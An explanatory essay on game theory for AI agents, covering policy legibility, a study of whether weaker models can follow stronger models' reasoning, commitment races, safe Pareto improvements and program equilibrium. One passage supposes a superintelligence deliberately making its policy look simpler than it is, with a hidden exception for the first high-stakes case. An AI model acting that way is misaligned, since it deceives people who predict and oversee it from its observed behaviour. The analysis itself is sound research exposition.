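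A simple policy can be hard to exploit, even for a player with a more complicated one. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, showed that when two finite automata play a repeated zero-sum game, the larger one gains an advantage only if it is vastly larger. In matching pennies, an automaton with 100 states can repeat a random list of 100 moves. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, or about 10³⁰, and an opponent needs roughly that many states to identify the list. As the automata grow, an opponent gains almost nothing if its number of states is only the square or cube of the smaller automaton's.

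But this protection depends on the smaller player choosing the list well and keeping it secret. Being larger doesn't protect a player with a fixed weakness either, as KataGo's losses to Pelrine showed.

### What simplicity costs

The most obvious drawback of a simple policy is worse performance. *Limits to Legibility* illustrates this with AlphaGo, a Go program that combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that judges how promising a position is. A person can follow the sequences of moves that the search produces, but the network's judgement draws on a huge number of earlier games and is very hard to explain. If AlphaGo relied more on search and less on the network, people could follow more of its reasoning, but it would play worse. Similarly, a Go master who made only the moves he could best justify to a novice would be a much weaker player.

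A simple rule can also do badly in cases that nobody planned for. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit for tat, and Ann once defects by mistake. Bob copies her in the next round, she copies him in the one after, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2 per round instead of 3. A rule that sometimes forgave a defection would end the cycle, but it would be harder to analyse and might tempt the other player to defect more often. If Bob has bound himself to ordinary tit for tat, he can't stop the cycle even if he sees exactly what went wrong.

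Ann might also see a simple rule when the agent is following a more complicated one. *Limits to Legibility* describes how people often reach a conclusion by intuition and then come up with an argument for it. Refuting the argument doesn't change their minds, because they never relied on it. Someone could modify AlphaGo to do much the same, by having it pick out a few lines of play that happen to agree with the network's judgement. Those lines might convince a novice, but the novice would learn very little about why AlphaGo chose its move. A superintelligence could deliberately make its policy look simpler than it is. It might play tit for tat in a thousand small games but have an exception for the first one with high stakes, and Ann couldn't discover the exception by watching the small games.

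The essay suggests that it is sometimes better to admit that a judgement comes from a black box, and to describe the experience behind it and how often similar judgements have been right. Ann could use this track record to predict Bob in familiar cases, but it would help her much less in a new kind of situation, or if Bob had built it up to mislead her.

### Can weaker AI models follow stronger ones?

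In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether more capable AI models produce reasoning that is harder for weaker models to use. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each model attempted 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

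The researchers then gave two much smaller models the beginning of a piece of reasoning and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings, using only problems that all the large models had solved. They measured how helpful the reasoning was by how often the small models got the right answer, averaged over all these lengths. The table ranks the 12 models by how helpful and how short their reasoning was.

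| Model | Correct answers | Rank for helpfulness | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
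| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models produce some of the least helpful reasoning, and report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. But the correlation between the overall ranks in the table is only about −0.17, which is very weak evidence with 12 models. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a model can do well on both.

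The link with length is stronger (a correlation of 0.68), and longer reasoning tended to help the small models more. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for helpfulness, wrote more than eight times as much as Gemma-3-12B. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers cut everything from the point where the answer first appeared, which suggests that longer reasoning didn't help mainly by giving away the answer. The shortest explanation was therefore often not the easiest to use, because it left out steps that a weaker model needed.

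The team also asked small models to judge whether a piece of reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the errors they flagged were more likely to be real if the reasoning came from one of the more helpful models. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for the models' own mistakes, although the second figure fell to 0.48 after allowing for length. For inserted errors in the logic puzzles, helpful reasoning led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the small models catch more errors. In the science questions, the benefit disappeared after allowing for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

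Nobody had trained these models to be easy for weaker ones to follow. The team also tested three reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, and found almost no relation between their scores and helpfulness. The results suggest that capable models don't automatically become easy to follow, but they don't show how well a model could do if it had a reason to be. They also concern small models rather than human readers, and solved problems rather than policies. Someone who can follow how a model reached one answer may still not know what it would do in a different situation, which is what Ann needs to know about Bob.

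## What happens when both sides try to commit first?

Ann gets 4 in Chicken if she visibly commits to going straight before Bob commits to anything. Bob can gain in the same way, and each knows this about the other. If both commit to going straight without looking at what the other has done, they crash and get 0 each.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race between agents that choose only by expected consequences, so they don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more threats. Two such agents would both do better if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other.

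We can treat the choice between committing at once and looking first as a game of its own. In the table below, two drivers who both look first play the mixed equilibrium of Chicken and get an average payoff of 2 each.

| | Bob looks first | Bob commits at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann looks first** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann commits at once** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. Ann should commit at once if she thinks Bob is less than two-thirds likely to do so. In the new mixed equilibrium, each driver commits at once two-thirds of the time. Their average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.33, and they crash in about 47% of meetings instead of 25%.

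Agents can also get into this trouble when they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves early to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have got. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing $100, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $66.67 and Bob $33.33, which is two-thirds of the most each could have got. If Ann has bound herself to insist on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob on the Nash solution, each will see the other as a bully, and they will fight.

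Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem, but he points out that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, which people can't do.

### First in order of reasoning

An agent can win a commitment race even if it commits later than its opponent. Suppose Bob builds a self-driving car on Monday and Ann builds hers on Friday. Before he starts, Bob works out that Ann's car will go straight, so he builds his to swerve. Her policy shaped his, so she is the leader and gets 4. Ann led in the number game for the same reason.

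The outcome depends on how much each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits. An agent that reasons about its opponent's policy and then chooses the best response to it lets that policy determine its own. Mennen's proposal also relied on this timing, because the stronger agent had to restrict itself early enough in its reasoning for a weaker one to follow.

This gives an agent a reason not to think. Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski, pointed out in 2024 that an agent can learn something about its opponent's policy without observing or simulating it, perhaps just by making a rough guess based on the payoffs. If Bob suspects that a minute's thought would convince him that Ann will go straight, he may prefer to commit before thinking it through.

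But if both players refuse to think about each other, neither commitment can influence the other player.

### Would updateless agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky has argued that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. If Bob learns that Ann has committed to going straight, he can go straight too instead of swerving, provided that was part of the best policy beforehand. If Ann foresees this, she won't commit.

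Whether it was part of the best policy depends on what Bob believed at the start. Suppose he chooses between always going straight and doing the opposite of Ann. He thinks that with probability *r* she will read his policy before she decides, and that otherwise she will commit to going straight without reading it.

- If he always goes straight, he gets 4 when she reads his policy and 0 when she doesn't, for an average of 4*r*.
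- If he does the opposite of Ann, she goes straight in either case and he gets 1.

He should therefore always go straight if he thinks *r* is more than ¼. But Ann may also be updateless and have the same belief about him. Then both go straight and crash, and neither has made a mistake by the theory's standards.

Soto's main objection is that an agent that takes account of new information can avoid crashes, but others can exploit it. Ignoring the information makes the agent harder to exploit, but it then relies on the beliefs it had when it knew least. It can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Soto thinks there is less than an even chance that superintelligences could easily coordinate without getting into commitment races.

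Yudkowsky's argument shows that an agent can learn about a threat without having to give in to it, but it doesn't show how two agents with different starting beliefs can avoid a crash.

### Is there any simple rule that handles it?

Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, wrote that he had made little progress and that others seemed to have got stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve it either and had only been describing properties a solution would need.

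In a later comment, Kokotajlo suggested that perhaps no simple algorithm of the kind decision theorists usually propose does well among many different agents who learn about each other and can make binding commitments. Many people might do better than the best such algorithm because they have inherited norms of fairness and a dislike of being pushed around. He suggested that an AI could have something similar, such as a trained ability to recognise exploitation and a rule against accepting it. It could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain.

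He had also become more optimistic, because bullying pays only if enough of the others back down. For example, suppose Ann moves first in Chicken, and a fraction *n* of the drivers she might meet will do the same as she does, while the rest will do the opposite. Going straight gives her 4(1 − *n*) on average, and swerving gives her 1 + 2*n*, so she should swerve if *n* is more than half.

That works only if Ann is roughly right about *n*. One critic replied that the bullies may have bound themselves for the same reason as the resisters, to avoid losing bargaining power, and done so before they knew how many drivers would resist. Such bullies can't exploit resisters, but the two will still crash.

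### The claim that superintelligences can solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) has no real need to rush its commitment. It only has to commit before it reads the other agent's commitment, and before it has done so much thinking that the other agent can no longer read its commitment. Within those limits, it can think as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it doesn't simulate the other agent.

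An agent could immediately commit to an outrageous demand and ignore all argument, like a rock. The post claims that such agents have no power in practice, because either they are as stupid as real rocks or more intelligent beings made them, in which case others are really bargaining with the makers. But the race to commit first could also produce an agent that commits while it is still crude and becomes powerful later. Kokotajlo worries about young AIs for this reason, and clever makers don't help if they can't undo the commitment.

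The post also proposes a way to make clashes less damaging. Each side commits to taking a share of a pie. If the two shares add up to more than the whole, each side destroys part of what the other takes. If both demand 51%, each first cuts the other down to 49%. Each then destroys a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. This lowers both shares and triggers more destruction, until each side has 47%.

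In general, if both sides demand *d* percent, each ends up with 200 − 3*d* percent. If their demands overlap by 2%, together they lose 6% of the pie. If both demand 60%, each gets 20%, and if both demand two-thirds, nothing is left. The method works well only if the two sides already have nearly the same idea of a fair share. It also needs something divisible, and a driver in our game of Chicken can't swerve halfway.

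Within days, the post's author added notes saying that the argument might have a fatal flaw. Suppose Ann committed to going straight before thinking about how Bob would respond. The prospect of Bob resisting can't have deterred her, so he does better to swerve and get 1 instead of 0. He could adopt a policy of resisting everyone except those who committed without considering whether he would resist. But that policy rewards committing without thinking, which gives both sides a reason to race to commit first again. The author now claims only that the graded punishments might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

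A commenter also defended refusal, but for a different reason, and argued that if bullies could win by posing as thoughtless committers, everyone would start to suspect thoughtless committers and refuse them too, so the disguise would stop working. This argument may hold in a large population whose members learn from experience, but it is much less reassuring for a single meeting between two powerful agents.

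### Refusing to reward a bully

Ann can discourage bullies without always crashing into them. Suppose she publishes a policy of swerving if Bob's policy is to swerve when she does, so that each gets 3. If Bob has committed to going straight whatever she does, she goes straight 30% of the time and swerves otherwise. Bob then averages 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 he would get by being fair. Ann averages 0.7, only 0.3 less than if she always gave in. Bullying leaves Bob worse off than being fair whenever Ann's chance of going straight against a bully is above 25%.

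The same approach makes disagreements about fairness less costly. If Bob insists on splitting the $100 equally and Ann thinks he deserves only $33.33, she can accept his offer slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Each then averages a little under $33.33, so Bob gains nothing by asking for more than Ann thinks fair. Together they lose about a third of the money, rather than all of it as they would if she always refused.

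For this to work, Bob has to know about the policy before he commits, and Ann has to be able to recognise a fair policy. This is another reason for an agent to make its policy legible. If Ann can't understand a fair policy, she may treat it as a bully's.

### Commitments that can still be withdrawn

Another proposal is a compulsory delay. Ann and Bob might announce their commitments on Monday but wouldn't be bound by them until Friday. If both announced that they would go straight, they would have four days to notice the conflict, and each could withdraw on condition that the other did too.

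It matters that Bob offers to withdraw his commitment only if Ann withdraws hers. If he offered to withdraw whenever their commitments clashed, she could insist on going straight and wait for him to back down. She can't exploit the conditional offer, although one of them may still hold out in the hope that the other will give way by Friday.

A delay also works only if every agent commits through the same procedure. An agent that can bind itself instantly by some other means can do so during the delay, and the others then have to respond to a commitment they can't change.

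### Why a cheaper crash can make things worse

All these proposals try to prevent clashes. We could instead make clashes less harmful, but in Chicken this can backfire. Suppose better airbags raise each driver's payoff from a crash from 0 to 0.5. This makes going straight less risky, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight two-thirds of the time instead of half. They crash in 44% of meetings instead of 25%, and their average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.67.

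They might agree that both will swerve and get 3 each. But if Ann expects that without a deal she would go straight and Bob would swerve, she expects 4 and will refuse, and Bob may refuse for the same reason. As *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains, we can't say whether players would prefer a fixed payment to a game of Chicken without knowing which equilibrium they would reach.

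A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off.) DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define it as follows. Let *p* be a pair of policies, one for each player, and let *f* be a rule that turns every such pair into another pair. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

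*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for each player *i* and every pair *p*,

where *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, and at least one player does strictly better for at least one pair. The change is safe because the players don't have to agree on what would have happened without it.

### Replacing the threat

*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work Oesterheld did there in 2016. In its original form, an agent adopts a harmless extra goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about.

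In the earlier example of a threat, Bob demanded 10 from Ann, and retaliating would have cost her 50 and him 5. Suppose Ann now makes herself just as averse to being shot with a water pistol as she is to losing 50. If shooting her would cost Bob less than 5, he prefers to threaten her with the water pistol. She is as likely to pay as before, so he has no reason to change his demand. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she gets wet instead of losing 50.

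The new aversion must make Ann give in to the water pistol as often as she would to the original threat. If she gave in less often, Bob would go back to the original threat, and if she gave in more often, she would invite more threats.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a more general version for players who send representatives to play for them. The players jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available actions and to value the outcomes differently than the players do.

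### Chicken on paper

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a method that works in our game of Chicken if the payoffs are sums of money. Ann and Bob bind themselves to the following procedure.

1. They sell an outsider the right to any money left over at the end, and share the price equally.
2. Each writes "straight" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together.
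3. Whatever the papers say, both swerve on the road and get 3 each.
4. They make payments so that each keeps what the choices on paper would have brought in the original game. The outsider gets the rest.

If the outsider paid 2, the results are as follows.

| Choices on paper | Original payoffs | Outsider gets | Final payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| Ann goes straight, Bob swerves | 4, 1 | 1 | 5, 2 |
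| Both go straight | 0, 0 | 6 | 1, 1 |

Every payoff is 1 higher than in the original game, so the players have the same reasons as before to write "straight" or "swerve". Whoever would have won on the road wins on paper by the same margin, but nobody crashes. If each writes "straight" half the time, the outsider receives 2 on average, so 2 is a fair price. Ann and Bob then average 3 instead of 2, the same as if both always swerved. Ann and Bob can't keep the leftover money themselves, because that would make a crash on paper less bad for them and have the same effect as the airbags.

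The outsider doesn't have to pay the full 2, since any positive price makes both drivers better off. But the outsider must not be able to influence what the drivers write, and the drivers must not make other commitments before the sale. Otherwise the drivers could raise the price by making a crash on paper more likely. Everyone must also be able to enforce the payments.

The method also assumes that the drivers will play the paper version as they would have played the original. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption for games with the same structure. It is plausible, but an agent that cared about something missing from the table, such as a reputation for real crashes, might play differently.

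Sometimes the players don't need an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a version of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 9, and one driver has an extra option that he would never choose for himself. That option produces a larger total payoff than any other, so the drivers can agree to use it and pay each other so that every original payoff *v* becomes ½*v* + 2.5. What would have been a crash then costs each of them 2 instead of 9, while the winner still gets 5 and the loser gets 3 instead of 1.

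### Agreeing on which improvement to use

A game may have many safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. In these games, allowing payments made improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make it harder to bargain over which one to use.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial answer for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default policy. If the defaults would clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate, each names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap; otherwise, they keep to their defaults. Both programs need to use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule to another.

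Under certain assumptions, each player is at least as well off being willing to renegotiate up to a particular point. That point gives each player the least that player could get in any efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In Chicken, this is a payoff of 1, which a driver gets by swerving while the other goes straight. Both drivers would get this payoff after a clash, so neither would gain by provoking one instead of giving way.

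But neither would lose by it either. If Bob knows that a clash will give him 1 instead of 0, going straight is never worse for him than swerving. If both drivers reason like this, they always clash and get 1 each, which is less than the 2 they averaged without renegotiation. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player responds to a program willing to renegotiate exactly as it would respond to that program's default. To do better than before, both players must also choose their defaults as if a clash would still give them 0.

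Agents that can read each other's code won't necessarily use that ability in this way. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency also makes aggressive commitments more credible, and so more tempting. An agent that rushes into one may lose the chance to use a safe Pareto improvement later. If Ann has already welded her steering wheel in place, she can't promise to swerve on the road whatever is written on the papers, so she would have had to allow for the paper version before welding.

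## What is program equilibrium?

In a game of chicken, a driver who welds her steering wheel in place commits to driving straight, even if the other driver has welded his too. The two drivers would crash less often if each could commit to a rule that took the other's rule into account. Computer programs can do this because they can read each other's source code before acting. Game theorists study such rules using program games, in which players submit programs to act for them.

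### The program game

Take any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and call it the base game. Ann and Bob each submit a program without having seen the other's. Each program then receives the text of the other and outputs an action in the base game, or a probability for each action. Write *p*₁(*p*₂) for what player 1's program outputs after reading player 2's. Player *i*'s payoff in the program game is then

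*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff in the base game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. In other words, it is a pair of programs such that neither player would have done better by submitting a different program, given what the other submitted.

The players choose their programs simultaneously, but each program can read the other's code. Each side's action can therefore depend on the other's, which *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* calls a loop. In a sequential game, only the second player can respond to the first, while in a program game each player is both a leader and a follower.

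### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The best-known program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has three lines.

1. Read the other player's program.
2. If it is identical to this program, character for character, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, because it cooperates only with a clique of its own copies. It needs access to its own text to make the comparison. The rules of the game can provide that access, or the programmer can use a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text.

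Suppose Ann has submitted CliqueBot. If Bob submits it too, both programs find a match at line 2 and cooperate, so each player gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program reaches line 3 and defects. Bob then gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates, however clever it is. Bob's best response to CliqueBot is therefore CliqueBot, and the same is true for Ann, so the two copies form an equilibrium.

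Defecting still dominates cooperating in the base game. If Bob could change his program's output from "cooperate" to "defect" without changing anything else, he would get 4. But he can change the output only by changing the program, and Ann's program responds to that change.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which also cooperate with it.

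In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same answer, so they should cooperate, since they will either both cooperate or both defect. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality", and decision theorists still dispute it. Two players who submit CliqueBot can cooperate without relying on this argument, because each is giving a best response to a program that reacts to the program they submit.

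### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

The economist Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, using the mathematical theory of what computers can calculate. Ken Binmore then imagined players who exchange numbers encoding their programs before a game begins, but he rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. J. V. Howard independently found McAfee's program in 1988 and wrote it in the programming language BASIC. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the idea in a 1998 book.

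Program equilibrium got its present name from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz traced the idea to von Neumann's principle, from the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Von Neumann also helped found game theory, but it took about forty years for anyone to apply the principle to game theory in this way.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) generalised the model beyond computers. Each player chooses a commitment device, which can be anything that picks the player's action in response to the other player's device. One example is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only if the other spouse also hired a flexible one. The lawyers know one another's types. If both spouses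 hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching.

Kalai and colleagues also let each player decline to commit. A spouse can act without a lawyer, and then the other side's lawyer can't tell what he will do. A flexible lawyer is aggressive towards such a spouse, so the spouse gets at most 1, the same as if he had openly hired a tough lawyer.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The copying trick works for many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The outcomes it works for depend on each player's minimax payoff, which is the most a player can get when the others try to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob hurts Ann most by defecting, and her best reply then gets her 1, which is her minimax payoff.

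Tennenholtz proved that a combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if some choice of strategies in the base game produces it and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

The proof extends CliqueBot. Choose any outcome that satisfies the two conditions, and have both players submit this program.

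1. If the other program is identical to this one, play this player's part in the chosen outcome.
2. Otherwise, play whatever holds the other player down to the minimax payoff.

A player who submits a different program gets at most their minimax payoff, and the chosen outcome gives them at least that much, so nobody gains by deviating. With three or more players, the program also has to identify which other player deviated and punish that player.

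Conversely, no equilibrium of a two-player game can give Ann less than her minimax payoff. She always has a strategy, perhaps a mixed one, that guarantees her at least this much whatever Bob does, and she could submit a program that plays it without reading Bob's program.

The theorem adds nothing in matching pennies, because the game is zero-sum and both minimax payoffs are 0. It adds a lot in Chicken, including an equilibrium in which both drivers get 3. Each driver's minimax payoff is 1, so two programs that swerve against a copy of themselves and go straight against anything else are in equilibrium.

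Tennenholtz's programs still can't achieve some good outcomes. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give them 5 each on average. But the programs randomise separately, so sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. The highest equal payoff they can get is about 3.1 each on average, when each fights with probability 62.5%.

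Kalai and colleagues close the gap with a lottery that both players control. For example, each could put a randomly chosen 0 or 1 in their device. Ann fights if the digits match, and Bob fights if they differ. If either player picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, the other can't affect the odds. With such lotteries, a two-player game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that a shared coin could produce, provided each player gets at least their minimax payoff.

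### Which equilibrium will they reach?

Being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate, and it doesn't determine how they share the gains. In Filan's interview, for example, Oesterheld describes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time.

Suppose Ann is the one who always cooperates. She gets 3 when Bob cooperates and never takes 1 for herself, so she averages 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Bob always gets 3 from her and takes an extra 1 in the 40% of cases where he defects, so he averages 3.4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If Ann submitted a program that cooperated less often, it would no longer be a copy of Bob's, so Bob's program would always defect and she would get at most 1.

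In general, if Ann cooperates with probability *a* and Bob with probability *b*, she averages 3*b* + 1 − *a*, which is at least 1 when *a* is no more than 3*b*. The folk theorem therefore allows any pair of probabilities in which each player cooperates at least a third as often as the other. In the most unequal case, Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates a third of the time. Ann then averages 1, the same as if neither cooperated, and Bob averages about 3.67.

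The table shows what happens if each player chooses one of three programs: CliqueBot, the program for the 60% outcome (with Ann always cooperating), or a program that always defects.

| | Bob: CliqueBot | Bob: 60% program | Bob: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: 60% program** | 1, 1 | 1.8, 3.4 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

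Any pair of identical programs is an equilibrium, including two programs that always defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves this for every base game. Any base-game equilibrium in definite actions is also an equilibrium of the program game, because the players can submit programs that ignore each other and play those actions. If Ann hopes for equal shares and Bob hopes for the larger share, they may submit different programs and get 1 each, even though both wanted to cooperate.

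In the divorce example, where the list of options is short, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. But when players can submit any program, no program is best against every opponent. For example, Bob might submit a perverse program that cooperates only with programs that always defect. Against it, CliqueBot gets 1, while a program that always defects gets 4.

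### How an extra space can end cooperation

CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. If Bob types one more space than Ann, the texts differ and both programs defect. They also defect if he writes the same rule in another order, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but Oesterheld points out that people may write their programs independently, at different times, and for purposes much more complicated than one Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of different CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

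In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a typing error reduces each payoff from 3 to 1, which is what the players would have got without programs. The same error would be worse in Chicken. Two programs that swerve only for an exact copy would both go straight, and each driver would get 0, although both had meant to swerve.

One fix is to give the program a list of other programs with which it should cooperate. But then each programmer must think of the other's program in advance, and must list only programs that would cooperate in return. The economist Mikio Nakayama extended Howard's program to recognise a family of similar programs, so that it cooperates with more programs, though still not with those outside the family.

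A looser comparison can also make a program exploitable. Filan took part in a tournament of short programs in which many entrants cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a particular phrase promising cooperation. But a program can contain the phrase and still defect. Oesterheld thinks, from memory, that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words that other programs checked for and defected anyway.

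### What would a robust program do?

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, not how its code is written. It might try to prove that the other program will cooperate, or run it to find out. Changing a space or the order of two lines would then make no difference.

Researchers on program games broadly agree on this aim, but they have not turned it into a formal solution concept that specifies which outcomes count as solutions, as Nash equilibrium does. When Oesterheld and his co-authors presented their work at a conference, a game theorist told them he found this strange. Nash equilibrium doesn't capture robustness. It requires only that neither player can gain by changing programs while the other's program stays the same, and a pair of CliqueBots meets that requirement. Robustness concerns what happens when two well-meaning players write slightly different programs.

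It is hard to say which differences should be harmless. Suppose Bob's program cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. Whether Ann's program should ignore this, defect slightly more often itself, or stop cooperating probably depends on the game.

Defining "behaviour" is also difficult. A rule that programs must treat two opponents alike if they always act alike wouldn't cover CliqueBot and its reordered version, because each cooperates with itself and defects against the other. Filan suggests judging programs only by how they act towards opponents that already ignore spelling, but that makes the definition refer to itself. Oesterheld says he and his co-authors used a recursive definition for programs that work by simulation, partly to deal with this problem.

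### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the code each player shows is the code that will run. If Bob could show CliqueBot but run a program that always defects, Ann's program would cooperate and he would get 4. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) likewise assumes that each institution can see the other's true operating procedures.

It also matters that the players submit their programs without seeing each other's. Suppose Ann could publish hers first. She could demand that Bob submit the same text, which would make his program always cooperate and hers cooperate 34% of the time. Bob would average 1.02 if he complied and get at most 1 if he didn't. If he complied, Ann would average 3.66. Publishing first would make her the leader again, so both players would have a reason to race to publish.

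The programs must also finish running. If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, both may run forever. Tennenholtz avoided this by using a programming language without loops. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allowed general programs but reduced the payoffs the longer the programs ran. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggested treating a program that never stops as if it had defected. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, left the payoffs undefined when a program never stops and considered only programs that do stop.

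Commitments outside computers can be circular too. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises. Kalai and colleagues therefore require each commitment device to respond to the text of the other's commitment rather than to the resulting action, which rules out both advertisements.

### What does the model represent?

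Tennenholtz had in mind software that acts for people on the internet, and mentioned eBay's automatic bidding as a simple example. Cooper and colleagues add that the programs could be AI agents, smart contracts (agreements that a computer network carries out automatically), or the written prompts people give to language models. But the model doesn't fit some contests between machines, such as trading, where owners usually keep their programs' code secret because one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

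Institutions also have rules that others can read, such as a government's constitution and laws. If a government has a public policy of never negotiating with terrorists, others can tell how it will respond. Oesterheld sees this as some evidence that AI agents could be similarly transparent to one another. The comparison is loose, because officials can reinterpret or break a rule, while a computer executes its code as written.

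A shop that promises to match any competitor's price makes the same kind of conditional commitment. If all the shops in a market do this, none can win customers by cutting its price, and Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that each shop then does best by charging the monopoly price. The shops' cooperation harms their customers, but the theory of program equilibrium doesn't include that harm because the customers are not players.

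Critch and colleagues question whether the analysis should start from equilibrium. To choose a best response, Ann must know how each program she might submit would fare against Bob's. This is easy if Bob submits CliqueBot, but they show that even experts may guess wrongly what two short programs will do when the programs reason about each other. They argue that it makes little sense to assume that designers are in equilibrium when the designers can't foresee the result of a single game.

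## How can programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

Two CliqueBots stop cooperating if one player adds a single space to their copy of the code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed a more robust program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

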